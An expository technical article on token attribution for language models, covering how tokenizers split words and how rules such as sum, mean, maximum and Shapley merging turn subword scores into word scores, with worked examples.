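# Subword, Word and Phrase Units in Token Attribution for Language Models

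## Tokens, words and what an attribution score measures

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and a classifier built from such a model assigns one to each label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Token attribution methods explain one such output by giving each part of the input an attribution score, which measures how much that part contributed to the output. Developers use the scores to find out, for instance, whether a classifier relied on the word "dull" or on an actor's name.

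Language models take in text as tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word (a subword), a punctuation mark or a few bytes. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software library for attribution in text-generating models, gives the example of "Explanation", which a tokenizer may cut into "Expl" and "anation". An attribution method then scores each piece separately, but the reader wants a score for the whole word. Suppose "Expl" gets 0.5 and "anation" gets −0.2. Adding the scores gives 0.3 for the word, averaging them gives 0.15, and taking the larger gives 0.5. Sarti and colleagues call this combining step "fundamental but often overlooked".

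### How tokenizers divide words

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle words absent from its training text. The algorithm starts with single characters and an end-of-word mark. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a preset number of merges. In their toy example, four merges on the training words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" produce the symbols "low" and "er" (with the end mark). The tokenizer then splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

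This procedure keeps common words whole. The letters of a frequent word form frequent pairs, so the algorithm merges them early and keeps merging until the word is one symbol. A rare word may stay split because its pairs may not become the most frequent before the algorithm reaches its merge limit. Some models, including GPT-2, apply the same algorithm to bytes instead of characters.

WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's 2018 model BERT, also builds its vocabulary by merging. According to *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization, it chooses the merge that most raises the probability of the training text under a simple language model, whereas BPE chooses the most frequent pair. WordPiece also splits new text differently from BPE. As *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes, it first cuts the text at spaces and punctuation, then,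 within each word, repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary item that matches the start of what remains. The mark `##` shows that a token continues a word, so "johanson" may become `johan` and `##son`. In one of the paper's toy vocabularies, "abcdx" is a single token but "abcdz" breaks into `a`, `##b`, `##c` and `##dz`, so changing one letter replaces one attribution score with four.

SentencePiece is a software package that offers both BPE and the unigram language model algorithm. Kudo and Richardson (2018) designed it to work on raw text because Japanese and Chinese do not put spaces between words. It treats the space as an ordinary symbol, written `▁`, and splits "Hello world." into `Hello`, `▁wor`, `ld` and `.`. A learned token can therefore run across two words, in which case its single score covers both. The unigram algorithm works in the opposite direction from BPE, starting with far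 too many candidate tokens, estimating a probability for each, dropping the least probable and repeating. Any string then has several possible splits with different probabilities. When Kudo and Richardson sampled five splits of "New York", the number of tokens ranged from three to six, counting a space symbol that stood alone as a token.

None of these algorithms splits text by meaning. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) reports that multilingual BERT (mBERT) cuts the Spanish "desagradable" ("unpleasant") into `desa`, `##grada` and `##ble`, while a BERT trained only on Spanish keeps the word whole. The word therefore has three attribution scores in mBERT and one in the Spanish model.

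Two statistics describe how much a tokenizer splits. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, define fertility as the average number of tokens per word. Its minimum is 1, when the vocabulary contains every word in the text. The splitting ratio is the share of words that the tokenizer cuts into at least two tokens. Zhao and Aletras measured both on English text for four models:

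| Model | Tokenizer | Fertility | Splitting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (English) | WordPiece | 1.115 | 5.9% |
| RoBERTa (English) | BPE | 1.125 | 7.6% |
| mBERT (104 languages) | WordPiece | 1.179 | 11.1% |
| XLM-R (100 languages) | SentencePiece | 1.319 | 26.1% |

XLM-R splits far more English words than RoBERTa, but into slightly fewer pieces each, with about 2.2 tokens per split word compared with about 2.6 in RoBERTa. These figures are calculated from the two columns. Subtracting 1 from the average number of tokens per word and dividing by the splitting ratio gives the extra tokens per split word, and adding 1 gives the total.

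XLM-R also has the largest vocabulary of the four, about 250,000 tokens against RoBERTa's 50,000, but Zhao and Aletras suggest that much of it is reserved for other languages. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023) found that when the languages stayed the same, fertility fell in every case as the vocabulary grew, but it rose sharply when a tokenizer trained on one language was applied to others. Rust and colleagues found that mBERT's fertility was close to that of single-language models for English, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese, and much higher for Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish. *LAMB* (2026), a study of Latin models, compared 12 tokenizers and found that lower fertility went with better part-of-speech tagging (a correlation of −0.94), though it cautions that fertility may partly reflect how much the training texts overlap.

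### Four ways to score a token

Every attribution method explains a single number, written here as F(x) for an input x. For a classifier, F(x) is usually the probability of the chosen label or its logit, the raw score before conversion into a probability. For a generated answer, there are more options. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sums the log-probabilities of all the output tokens and gives each input token one score for the whole answer. Sarti and colleagues' library instead produces a table with a score for every pair of input and output tokens.

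**Gradient times input.** A model represents token i as an embedding, a list of numbers $e_{i1}, e_{i2}, \dots$. The gradient measures how fast F changes as one of these numbers changes, and the method multiplies it by the number itself:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

Gradient methods give one number per embedding dimension, which the user then reduces to one per token, here by adding. Some studies use the length of the vector instead, which loses the sign. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the method can fail. Their example is a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, although x accounts for the whole rise.

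**Integrated gradients.** Their remedy is to compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information, and to collect the gradients along the straight line between the two. With $e'$ for the baseline embeddings:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k (e_{ik}-e'_{ik})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e'+\alpha(e-e')\big)}{\partial e_{ik}}\,d\alpha$$

In the example just given, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average slope of one half, times the distance of 2, gives a score of 1, which is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The scores add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline, a property called completeness:

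$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(x)-F(x')$$

In practice, software approximates the integral in integrated gradients with a sum. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and uses 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. For text, it recommends an all-zero embedding as the baseline. No actual text has such an embedding, but the paper argues that the choice is reasonable because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

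**Removal of one token.** This method needs no gradients. It replaces token i with a neutral filler and records the change in the output:

$$\phi_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with token } i \text{ replaced})$$

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the tokenizer's padding token as the filler and the answer's logit as F. A negative score means that the model became more confident without the token.

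**The Shapley value.** The effect of removing a token depends on what else is present. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging. Start from the baseline, add the n tokens one at a time, and note how much the output changes when token i arrives. Then take the mean over all n! possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\big]$$

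Here $P_i^\pi$ is the set of tokens that come before i in the order π, and v(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present. These scores also satisfy completeness. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made the approach popular under the name SHAP and proposed ways to estimate the values, since exact calculation is rarely feasible. A text of 20 tokens already has over a million subsets. The name also covers more than one quantity because, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out, the result depends on how one turns a feature off. Some methods switch it to a baseline value, while others average over plausible values or retrain the model without it.

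These methods can give very different scores even for a simple function. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives the first number a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, because the first is smaller all along the path from baseline to input. Gradient times input gives the same scores. The Shapley values are one half each, because whichever number is added last produces the entire rise. Removal gives each number a score of 1, because resetting either one to 0 brings the output back to 0, so the scores add up to twice the actual change. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to compare integrated gradients with Shapley values, and concede that preferring one of the two answers is somewhat subjective.

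### Faithfulness and plausibility

If correct methods can disagree, we need a standard for judging explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. To illustrate the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation.

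Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust, though the highlights would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning. Since no explanation is likely to be perfectly faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree.

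They also identify, but do not endorse, the assumption behind heat maps of scores that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption is especially doubtful for subwords, because "Expl" and "anation" mean little separately, and a model that recognises the word presumably uses both.

The usual tests of faithfulness delete text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer, define two. Let m be the model's probability for its original prediction, and r the part of the text that the explanation picks out:

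$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the evidence should lower the probability of the model's prediction, and sufficiency should be low, because the evidence alone should be enough to support that prediction. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the results. Readers have to check which version of these measures a study uses, since Zhao and Aletras, for example, rescale sufficiency so that higher is better.

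On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights did better on one standard and LIME on the other. Attention weights, which a model computes internally to mix information between tokens, agreed better with human annotators (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on altered copies of the text, did better on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). These tests count the top 10 per cent in tokens, so the procedure can delete "Expl" and leave "anation" in place.

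### Choosing a unit and a way to score it

Presenting attribution scores requires choosing a unit, the piece of text that receives one score. Words suit most readers, but separate subword scores can also be useful. *DePass* (2025), which introduces an attribution method, notes that scores "may disperse across subword tokens", yet a high score on one subword can hint at what triggers the model's memory of the full word. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) found in heat maps for Turkish that stems supplied the broad meaning while suffixes shifted the decision, which a single score per word would hide. Larger units may be more useful for long texts, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports scores for whole sentences.

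Choosing how to score a unit is separate from choosing the unit itself. One can compute the score from token scores with an aggregation rule. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum over a word's tokens, while *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds their SHAP values. One can also measure the score directly by removing all the unit's tokens together, which is called joint removal. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) did this by erasing words or phrases and recording the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label.

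The two routes can give different numbers even with the same method. If the two inputs of the "smaller of two numbers" function were the subwords of one word, adding their removal scores would give the word a score of 2, while removing them together would give it 1. Adding their integrated gradients or Shapley values would also give 1, but only because the word is the entire input. In a longer text, completeness fixes the total over all the tokens but doesn't determine how much of that total any one word receives.

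## Combining subword scores into a word score

A word score computed from token scores depends on which tokens count as part of the word and which formula combines them. Both choices are easy to miss because several of the studies below state their formula only in a footnote or appendix.

### Assigning tokens to words

Most tokenizer libraries return character offsets, the positions in the original text where each token starts and ends. If characters are counted from 0, the word "unfunny" in the text "so unfunny." runs from position 3 up to, but not including, position 10. If the tokenizer cuts it into "un" (3 to 5) and "funny" (5 to 10), both ranges lie inside the word's range, so both tokens belong to the word. The full stop (10 to 11) lies outside and forms its own unit. Some tokenizers count the space before a word as part of its first token. In that case, the token for "un" starts at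 2, and the user has to trim the space before matching.

A quick way to group tokens into words is to use the marks that tokenizers attach to them. WordPiece puts `##` on a token that continues a word. SentencePiece puts `▁` on a token that starts a new word, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa use `Ġ` in the same way for tokens that follow a space. Other BPE tokenizers mark the pieces that do not finish a word. NeuroX, a library for analysing models' internal representations, has a function that expects `@@` at the end of every such piece. *Explaining News Bias Detection* uses both the marks and each token's position in the original text.

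Grouping subwords by their marks alone can go wrong because many marks record only spaces. In RoBERTa, a full stop after "dull" has no `Ġ`, so this method joins it to "dull" and mixes its score into the word's. BERT keeps the same full stop separate because it has no `##`. In a Turkish-to-English translation example from Sarti and colleagues, the last English unit after merging is "technician." with the full stop included. *Explaining News Bias Detection* adds a step that corrects such punctuation errors.

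Hyphens and numbers cause the same disagreement. Grouping by marks turns "slow-moving" into one unit in RoBERTa and three in BERT ("slow", "-" and "moving"), and does the same to "3.5". Readers will normally want the number kept whole. Either division can be reasonable for a hyphenated word, but a study that compares two models has to use the same one for both. If the study compares scores with human annotations, its units have to match the annotators' list of words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, showed annotators film reviews in which "don't" appears as two words, "do" and "n't", so each half needs its own score.

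Models also add special tokens to the text, such as the separator that BERT places at the end. These tokens don't correspond to any word, but their scores can be large. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. Showing special tokens as separate units is safest. If the user leaves them out, the remaining scores may no longer add up to the change in the output, even when the method has completeness.

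In scripts without spaces, the marks are little help. A Japanese sentence may contain only one `▁`, at its beginning, so grouping by marks would make the whole sentence one word. The user needs a separate program to find the words, and different programs sometimes divide the same sentence differently. Tokenizers that work on bytes may also split a Chinese character, which usually takes three bytes, into several tokens, which then have to go to the same word.

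If a single token covers both words of "New York" and scores 0.30, the score doesn't show how much belongs to each word. Giving 0.30 to each word counts it twice, and giving each 0.15 is a guess. Treating the two words as one unit keeps the score exact. In any language, it is worth checking that every token, including the special ones, belongs to exactly one unit.

### Nine rules on one example

Suppose that a classifier labels a film review as negative and that F is the logit for "negative". The word "terrible" is a single token with a score of 0.40. "Unconvincing" has four pieces, with scores of 0.05, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. "Unfunny" has two pieces that pull in opposite directions: "un" has +0.30 and "funny" has −0.25. For a word whose pieces have the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the common aggregation rules give these results:

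| Rule | Formula | terrible | unconvincing | unfunny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_i s_i$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Largest absolute value, with its sign | the $s_i$ with the largest $\lvert s_i\rvert$ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum of absolute values | $\sum_i \lvert s_i\rvert$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
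| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$ | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Sum of positive scores | $\sum_i \max(s_i, 0)$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| First piece | $s_1$ | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Last piece | $s_n$ | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

"Unconvincing" comes first under the sum, second under the mean, and last under the L2 norm.

### Sum and mean

The sum is the only rule in the table that always preserves completeness. Since every token belongs to exactly one word, the word scores have the same total as the token scores, which is 1.05 here. The three means add up to 0.575. *Explaining News Bias Detection* sums SHAP values for this reason.

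The usual worry about summing is that it favours words with many pieces. For example, "unconvincing" ranks above "terrible" although none of its four pieces scores as high. That ranking is correct if the pieces really raised the logit by 0.60 together. But token scores contain errors, for example because most software estimates Shapley values from a sample of token combinations. If the errors are independent and equally large, the typical error for a four-piece word is twice that of a single token when the scores are summed, and half when they are averaged. Chance alone will therefore push heavily split words towards both ends of a ranking by sums, and single-token words towards both ends of a ranking by means.

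Summing subword scores could affect the results of *Explaining News Bias Detection*, which ranks words by the average size of their summed scores. For one of its two models, a version of RoBERTa, the top words include "heartlessness" and "flippantly". The tokenizer probably splits both of these rare words, so summing may account for part of their high rank. Repeating the ranking with the mean of each word's subword scores would show how large this effect is.

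The mean has the opposite weakness, because it lowers a word's score as the number of pieces grows, even for the same total. If the scores of a word's n pieces add up to T, their mean is T/n. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) uses the mean to highlight words for human readers. Its example is "ailments", which BERT's tokenizer cuts into `ai`, `##lm` and `##ents`. For whole sentences, the paper adds the token scores instead, relying on the completeness of SHAP and integrated gradients.

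The mean suits the way Zafar and colleagues chose what to highlight. They started with the highest score and continued until they had highlighted 10 per cent of the text's tokens. A word of four subwords counts as four tokens towards that limit, and the mean gives the word's score per token.

### Maximum and largest absolute value

Studies that compare attribution scores with human annotations often use the maximum subword score as the word's score. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues did this in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, which have different tokenizers. People had marked the words that justified a text's label, such as the label "nurse" for a short biography. Eberle and colleagues compared the words that a majority of annotators had marked with the same number of top-scoring words from the model's explanation. Chiang and Lee also took the maximum, but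 they set the number of words to the average length of three people's annotations, rounded down.

Only the order of the words matters in such a comparison, so it does not need completeness. The aggregation rule can still change the result by changing the order. Suppose an annotator marks only "terrible" in the example above, so the comparison selects one word. The mean and the maximum both select "terrible", matching the annotator, but the sum selects "unconvincing".

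The maximum keeps a word's score high when one piece scores high and the others score low. If "terrible" had a second piece with a score of zero, its maximum would still be 0.40, while its mean would fall to 0.20. But when the evidence is spread evenly over the pieces, the maximum falls as the number of pieces grows, just as the mean does. The maximum also ignores opposing evidence, so "unfunny" gets the same 0.30 as "unconvincing".

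The maximum works especially badly for words that count against the output. If the two pieces of a word have scores of −0.40 and −0.05, the maximum is −0.05, which is the weaker effect. This can happen in the study by Eberle and colleagues, since two of their three methods produce negative scores. Chiang and Lee's gradient methods avoid the problem because they score each token by the length of its gradient vector, which is never negative.

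Random error also raises the maximum. If all the true scores are zero and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a single-token word scores zero on average, but the maximum over four pieces averages about one standard deviation above zero. The four-piece word therefore looks influential although it has no effect.

Taking the largest absolute value and keeping its sign solves the problem with negative words, giving −0.40 in the case above. However, a small change in one subword's score can cause a large change in the word's score. If the score of "funny" changed from −0.25 to −0.31, the score of "unfunny" would change from +0.30 to −0.31, whereas the sum would change only from 0.05 to −0.01.

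### Unsigned and positive-only rules

The sum of absolute values measures how much the pieces affect the output in either direction. It is 0.55 for "unfunny", nearly as high as for "unconvincing", although the two pieces of "unfunny" almost cancel out. A reader cannot tell this from the absolute sum alone, but can if the ordinary sum (0.05) is shown beside it.

The L2 norm of a word's subword scores lies between their largest absolute value and the sum of their absolute values. Squaring the scores gives a few large ones more weight than many small ones, which explains why "unfunny" scores higher than "unconvincing". If a word's total score T is spread evenly over n subwords, its L2 norm is T/√n and its mean is T/n, so the norm dilutes the score less.

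Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, study methods that trace a model's answer to passages in its prompt. One of these methods, TokenShapley, scores individual tokens, so they add up the positive token scores in each passage to get a passage score. Like taking the maximum, this ignores opposing evidence, but it counts every token that supports the output. It is riskier for long units, such as the passages of about 500 tokens that make up their test documents, because many small positive errors can add up to a high score with no negative errors to offset them.

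### First or last piece

Using the score of a single piece is simple, but the result depends on where in the word the important piece is. Sarti and colleagues used the first token's score when they tested a Turkish-to-English translation system for gender bias. They scored 49 Turkish occupation names, some of which consist of several tokens, such as "bilim insanı" ("scientist", literally "science person"). The first token's score in that example can cover "bilim" at most. In a language such as Turkish, the first piece often contains the stem, so using only its score ignores the effect of the suffixes.

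*DePass* includes an example where using only the first piece's score would make a name seem not to matter. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieus is", the tokenizer splits the first name into "Daniel", which has a score of −0.01, and "le", which has a score of 1.31.

Using the last piece's score for the whole word makes more sense when the scores are for states inside the model. A model that reads from left to right has not processed the whole word until it reaches the last piece. Sarti and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that when GPT-2 recalls a fact about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, its internal state at the subject's last token plays an important part. This argument is much weaker for input scores, because each piece of the input can contribute directly to the output.

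### When scores connect pairs of words

Attention weights connect pairs of tokens, so a user has to merge both the attention to a split word and the attention from it. The weights from each token sum to 1. Clark and colleagues examined whether individual parts of BERT, called attention heads, follow grammatical relations between words, but the tokenizer had split about 8 per cent of the words in their data. They added the attention to the pieces of a split word and averaged the attention from them, which kept the total attention from each word at 1.

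Suppose that word A is one token and word B has two pieces. A gives 0.5 of its attention to itself, 0.3 to the first piece of B and 0.2 to the second, so it gives B a sum of 0.5. The first piece of B gives 0.2 to A and the second gives 0.4, so B gives A an average of 0.3 and gives the other 0.7 to itself. Each word's attention still totals 1. Adding the pieces' scores in both directions would give B a total of 2, and averaging them in both would give A a total of 0.75.

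Clark and colleagues then took the word that received the most attention as each head's prediction. One head's prediction was the correct verb for 86.8 per cent of direct objects. Split words have a small advantage here because their scores add up the attention to several pieces.

Score tables for generated text also have two dimensions, input tokens and output tokens. The log-probability of an output word is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces, each given the text before it. So if F is the log-probability of each output token and the method is gradient times input, integrated gradients or Shapley values, adding an input token's scores over the word's pieces gives its score for the whole word.

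### Merging pieces in Inseq

Sarti and colleagues' software library, Inseq, lets users chain several merging steps. The order matters for gradient methods, which initially give each token a separate score for every embedding dimension. In their example, `SubwordAggregator` first merges the pieces of each word within each dimension, and `SequenceAttributionAggregator` then reduces the dimensions to one number per word.

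According to the 2024 documentation of Inseq's *aggregation functions*, the default for merging token attribution scores is `absmax`, which keeps the score with the largest absolute value, including its sign. For output tokens, Inseq by default multiplies the probabilities of a word's pieces and adds their entropies, which measure the model's uncertainty. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 therefore give the word a probability of 0.4. Defaults can change between releases, so a user who wants attribution scores that add up should select the sum explicitly.

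An example with a two-piece word and two embedding dimensions shows why the order matters. The first piece has scores of 0.6 and −0.1, and the second has −0.2 and 0.5.

| Rule for merging pieces | Rule for reducing dimensions | Merge pieces first | Reduce dimensions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sum | L2 norm | 0.57 | 1.15 |
| Largest absolute value | Sum | 1.10 | 0.50 |
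| Largest absolute value | L2 norm | 0.78 | 0.61 |

If both steps are sums, their order makes no difference, because the calculation adds the same four numbers either way. The order also makes no difference if the user averages the pieces and sums the dimensions. With the L2 norm, merging the pieces first lets opposite scores cancel within a dimension, while reducing the dimensions first turns each piece into a positive length, so nothing cancels. Adding the pieces before taking the norm can therefore never give a larger result than adding their lengths.

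With `absmax`, merging first takes 0.6 from one piece and 0.5 from the other. The resulting pair belongs to neither piece, and its sum of 1.10 is greater than the word's total of 0.80. Reducing first keeps the score of one piece, which is easier to interpret.

Users face a similar problem when they compare two explanations. Sarti and colleagues compared the translations "She is a technician" and "He is a technician" by merging the subword pieces in each explanation and then subtracting one set of scores from the other. Changing "She" to "He" raised the pronoun's probability by 0.46 and lowered the score of the Turkish word for "technician" by 0.184.

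If a word had two pieces with scores of 0.5 and 0.1 in one explanation and 0.1 and 0.4 in the other, `absmax` would give word scores of 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting the first explanation's score from the second's gives −0.1. Subtracting piece by piece first gives −0.4 and +0.3, and `absmax` then selects −0.4. With the sum, the difference is −0.1 in either order.

### How much the choice matters on real scores

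None of these studies reports its results under several subword rules, so there is no good estimate of how often the choice changes a conclusion. *DePass* does print enough token scores for a small comparison. In one example, a model completes the prompt "grape: purple, banana: yellow, apple:" with "red". The tokenizer splits three of the five words, and the following figures come from applying three rules to the published scores:

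| Word | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| purple | 5.25, 0.14 | 5.39 | 2.70 | 5.25 |
| apple | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| grape | 1.52, 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| yellow | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| banana | 0.48, 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The three rules produce three different rankings. "Purple" comes first under the sum and the maximum, but "apple" comes first under the mean. This matters because it changes whether the explanation points mainly to the fruit in question or to the colour of another fruit. "Grape" is ahead of "yellow" only under the sum, by a margin too small to matter much. In all three split words, most of the score belongs to the first piece, so taking the mean almost halves the strongest score.

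One prompt cannot show which rule is better. *DePass* keeps all the pieces of a word together as one component throughout the calculation, so it uses none of these rules for words.

### Which rule fits which question

Summing subword scores from a method that satisfies completeness is usually the best way to measure how much of the output a word accounts for. The sum is also the easiest rule to check, because the word scores must have the same total as the token scores. It is less suitable for scores obtained by removing one token at a time, since several pieces of a word may each receive credit for the same effect.

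A developer who suspects that a classifier reacts to a particular fragment needs the largest absolute value and the subword that produced it. The sum of absolute values is more useful for finding every word that influences the model, whether for or against the output, and the ordinary sum should appear next to it. The mean gives only the average contribution per token, and works well when the space for highlighting is limited by the number of tokens.

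Choosing between the sum and the maximum is hardest when researchers compare explanations with human annotations. The maximum is common in these studies, but they do not show that it reflects how people choose words. Researchers can calculate agreement under both rules with almost no extra computation, since the token scores stay the same. If the attribution method with the highest agreement differs between the two rules, the study has not established which method agrees better with people.

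## Adding up the pieces compared with scoring the whole word

Summing token scores into word scores preserves the total for a text, but a word's sum can differ from the score the same method gives the word as a single unit. The size of the difference depends on the method and on how the word's pieces interact jointly with the rest of the text. A toy model with three tokens shows how the difference arises.

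Suppose a tokenizer cuts "not helpful" into "not", "help" and "##ful", and a classifier's output measures how favourable the text is. The output is 1 for "help" and "##ful" together, −1 for all three tokens, and 0 for every other subset, including the empty one. Neither piece of "helpful" changes the output without the other, and adding "not" to the full word reverses the output's sign.

Removing "help" from the full text changes the output from −1 to 0, so its removal score is −1. Removing "##ful" has the same effect, so the two scores add up to −2. Removing both pieces together also changes the output from −1 to 0, so the joint removal score is only −1. The sum counts the word's effect twice because removing either piece is enough to eliminate it.

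Shapley values avoid this double counting, but they too depend on the unit. Three tokens can arrive in six orders, and each row below shows how much the output changes as each token arrives:

| Order of arrival | "not" | "help" | "##ful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, help, ##ful | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| not, ##ful, help | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| help, not, ##ful | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| ##ful, not, help | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| help, ##ful, not | −2 | 0 | 1 |
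| ##ful, help, not | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **−2/3** | **−1/6** | **−1/6** |

The scores for the two pieces of "helpful" add up to −1/3. If "helpful" is a single unit, only two orders remain. The word contributes 1 when it is added before "not" and −1 when it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0. "Not" contributes −2 or 0, which averages −1. Both sets of scores total −1, as completeness requires, but they divide it differently between "not" and "helpful".

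The word has an effect only when its last piece arrives. In four of the six token orders, "not" is already present at that point, so the effect is −1. With whole words, this happens in one order out of two. If the tokenizer split "helpful" into four pieces and the classifier needed all of them, "not" would come before the last piece in four fifths of the orders, and the pieces would add up to −3/5, even though the classifier would respond to the full word in the same way.

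### Dividing the output into dividends

A general rule follows from writing the output as a sum of dividends, one for each subset of tokens. A dividend is the part of the output that the tokens in a set produce jointly and that no smaller set of them produces, as *Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) explains. With v(S) measured relative to the output on the baseline, the dividend of a set T is what remains of v(T) after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subsets:

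$$\Delta(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} \Delta(R), \qquad \Delta(\varnothing)=0$$

In the toy model, no token has an effect alone, so the three single-token dividends are 0. The pairs "not" with "help" and "not" with "##ful" also have dividends of 0, while "help" with "##ful" has a dividend of 1. The output for all three tokens is −1, and subtracting the pair's dividend of 1 leaves a three-token dividend of −2.

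The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the tokens that produce it. With |T| for the number of tokens in T:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}$$

"Help" therefore gets half of 1 plus a third of −2, which is −1/6, as in the table. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) uses dividends to compare several ways of scoring a group, including adding its members' Shapley values and merging the members into one.

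Merging the pieces of a word leaves every dividend the same size but can reduce the number of recipients. Suppose that a word has two pieces and that the other tokens stay separate. If r of those outside tokens help to produce a dividend, the word's share of it is as follows:

| Pieces of the word involved | Outside tokens involved | Share of the summed pieces | Share of the merged word |
|---|---|---|---|
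| One | r | 1/(r + 1) | 1/(r + 1) |
| Both | none | 1 | 1 |
| Both | r, at least one | 2/(r + 2) | 1/(r + 1) |

Only the last row produces a difference. Subtracting the merged share from the summed share and adding over all such sets gives the whole gap between the two word scores:

$$\phi_{\text{summed}} - \phi_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{T} \frac{r}{(r+1)(r+2)}\,\Delta(T)$$

Here T runs over the sets that contain both pieces and at least one outside token. The toy model has one such dividend, −2, with r = 1. One sixth of −2 is −1/3, which is the gap between −1/3 and 0. The fraction is also one sixth for r = 2, then falls to 0.15 for r = 3 and about 0.08 for r = 10. A dividend that involves many outside tokens therefore contributes less to the gap, but a long text can have many such dividends.

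The two scores agree when there are no such dividends or when their weighted effects cancel. A strong effect inside the word does not by itself make the scores differ, because both credit the word with all of it.

When a dividend involves q pieces of a longer word and r outside tokens, Kępczyński and Skibski's formulas give the summed pieces q/(q + r) of it and the merged word 1/(r + 1). With four pieces and one outside token, the shares are 4/5 and 1/2. Summing never gives a word a smaller share than merging does, as long as the other tokens stay separate, so it raises the score of a split word when the shared dividends are positive and lowers it when they are negative.

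In practice, a user who wants word scores will merge every split word in the text, so each dividend is divided equally among words instead of tokens. This can also change the score of a word that the tokenizer left whole. "Not" gets a third of the −2 dividend when "helpful" is in two pieces and half when it is merged. If two words each supply two pieces to a dividend, merging both doesn't change their shares, because each word gets half either way.

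Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that summed and merged scores agree if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of inputs, and the groups are statistically independent. Independence matters because their v(S) averages the output over the likely values of the missing inputs, given the ones present. In their simulations with a linear model of ten variables, stronger correlation widened the gap between the two scores even when the model contained no interactions. Both conditions are unrealistic for text, where words change one another's meaning and help to predict one another. However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the two scores can still agree when either condition fails.

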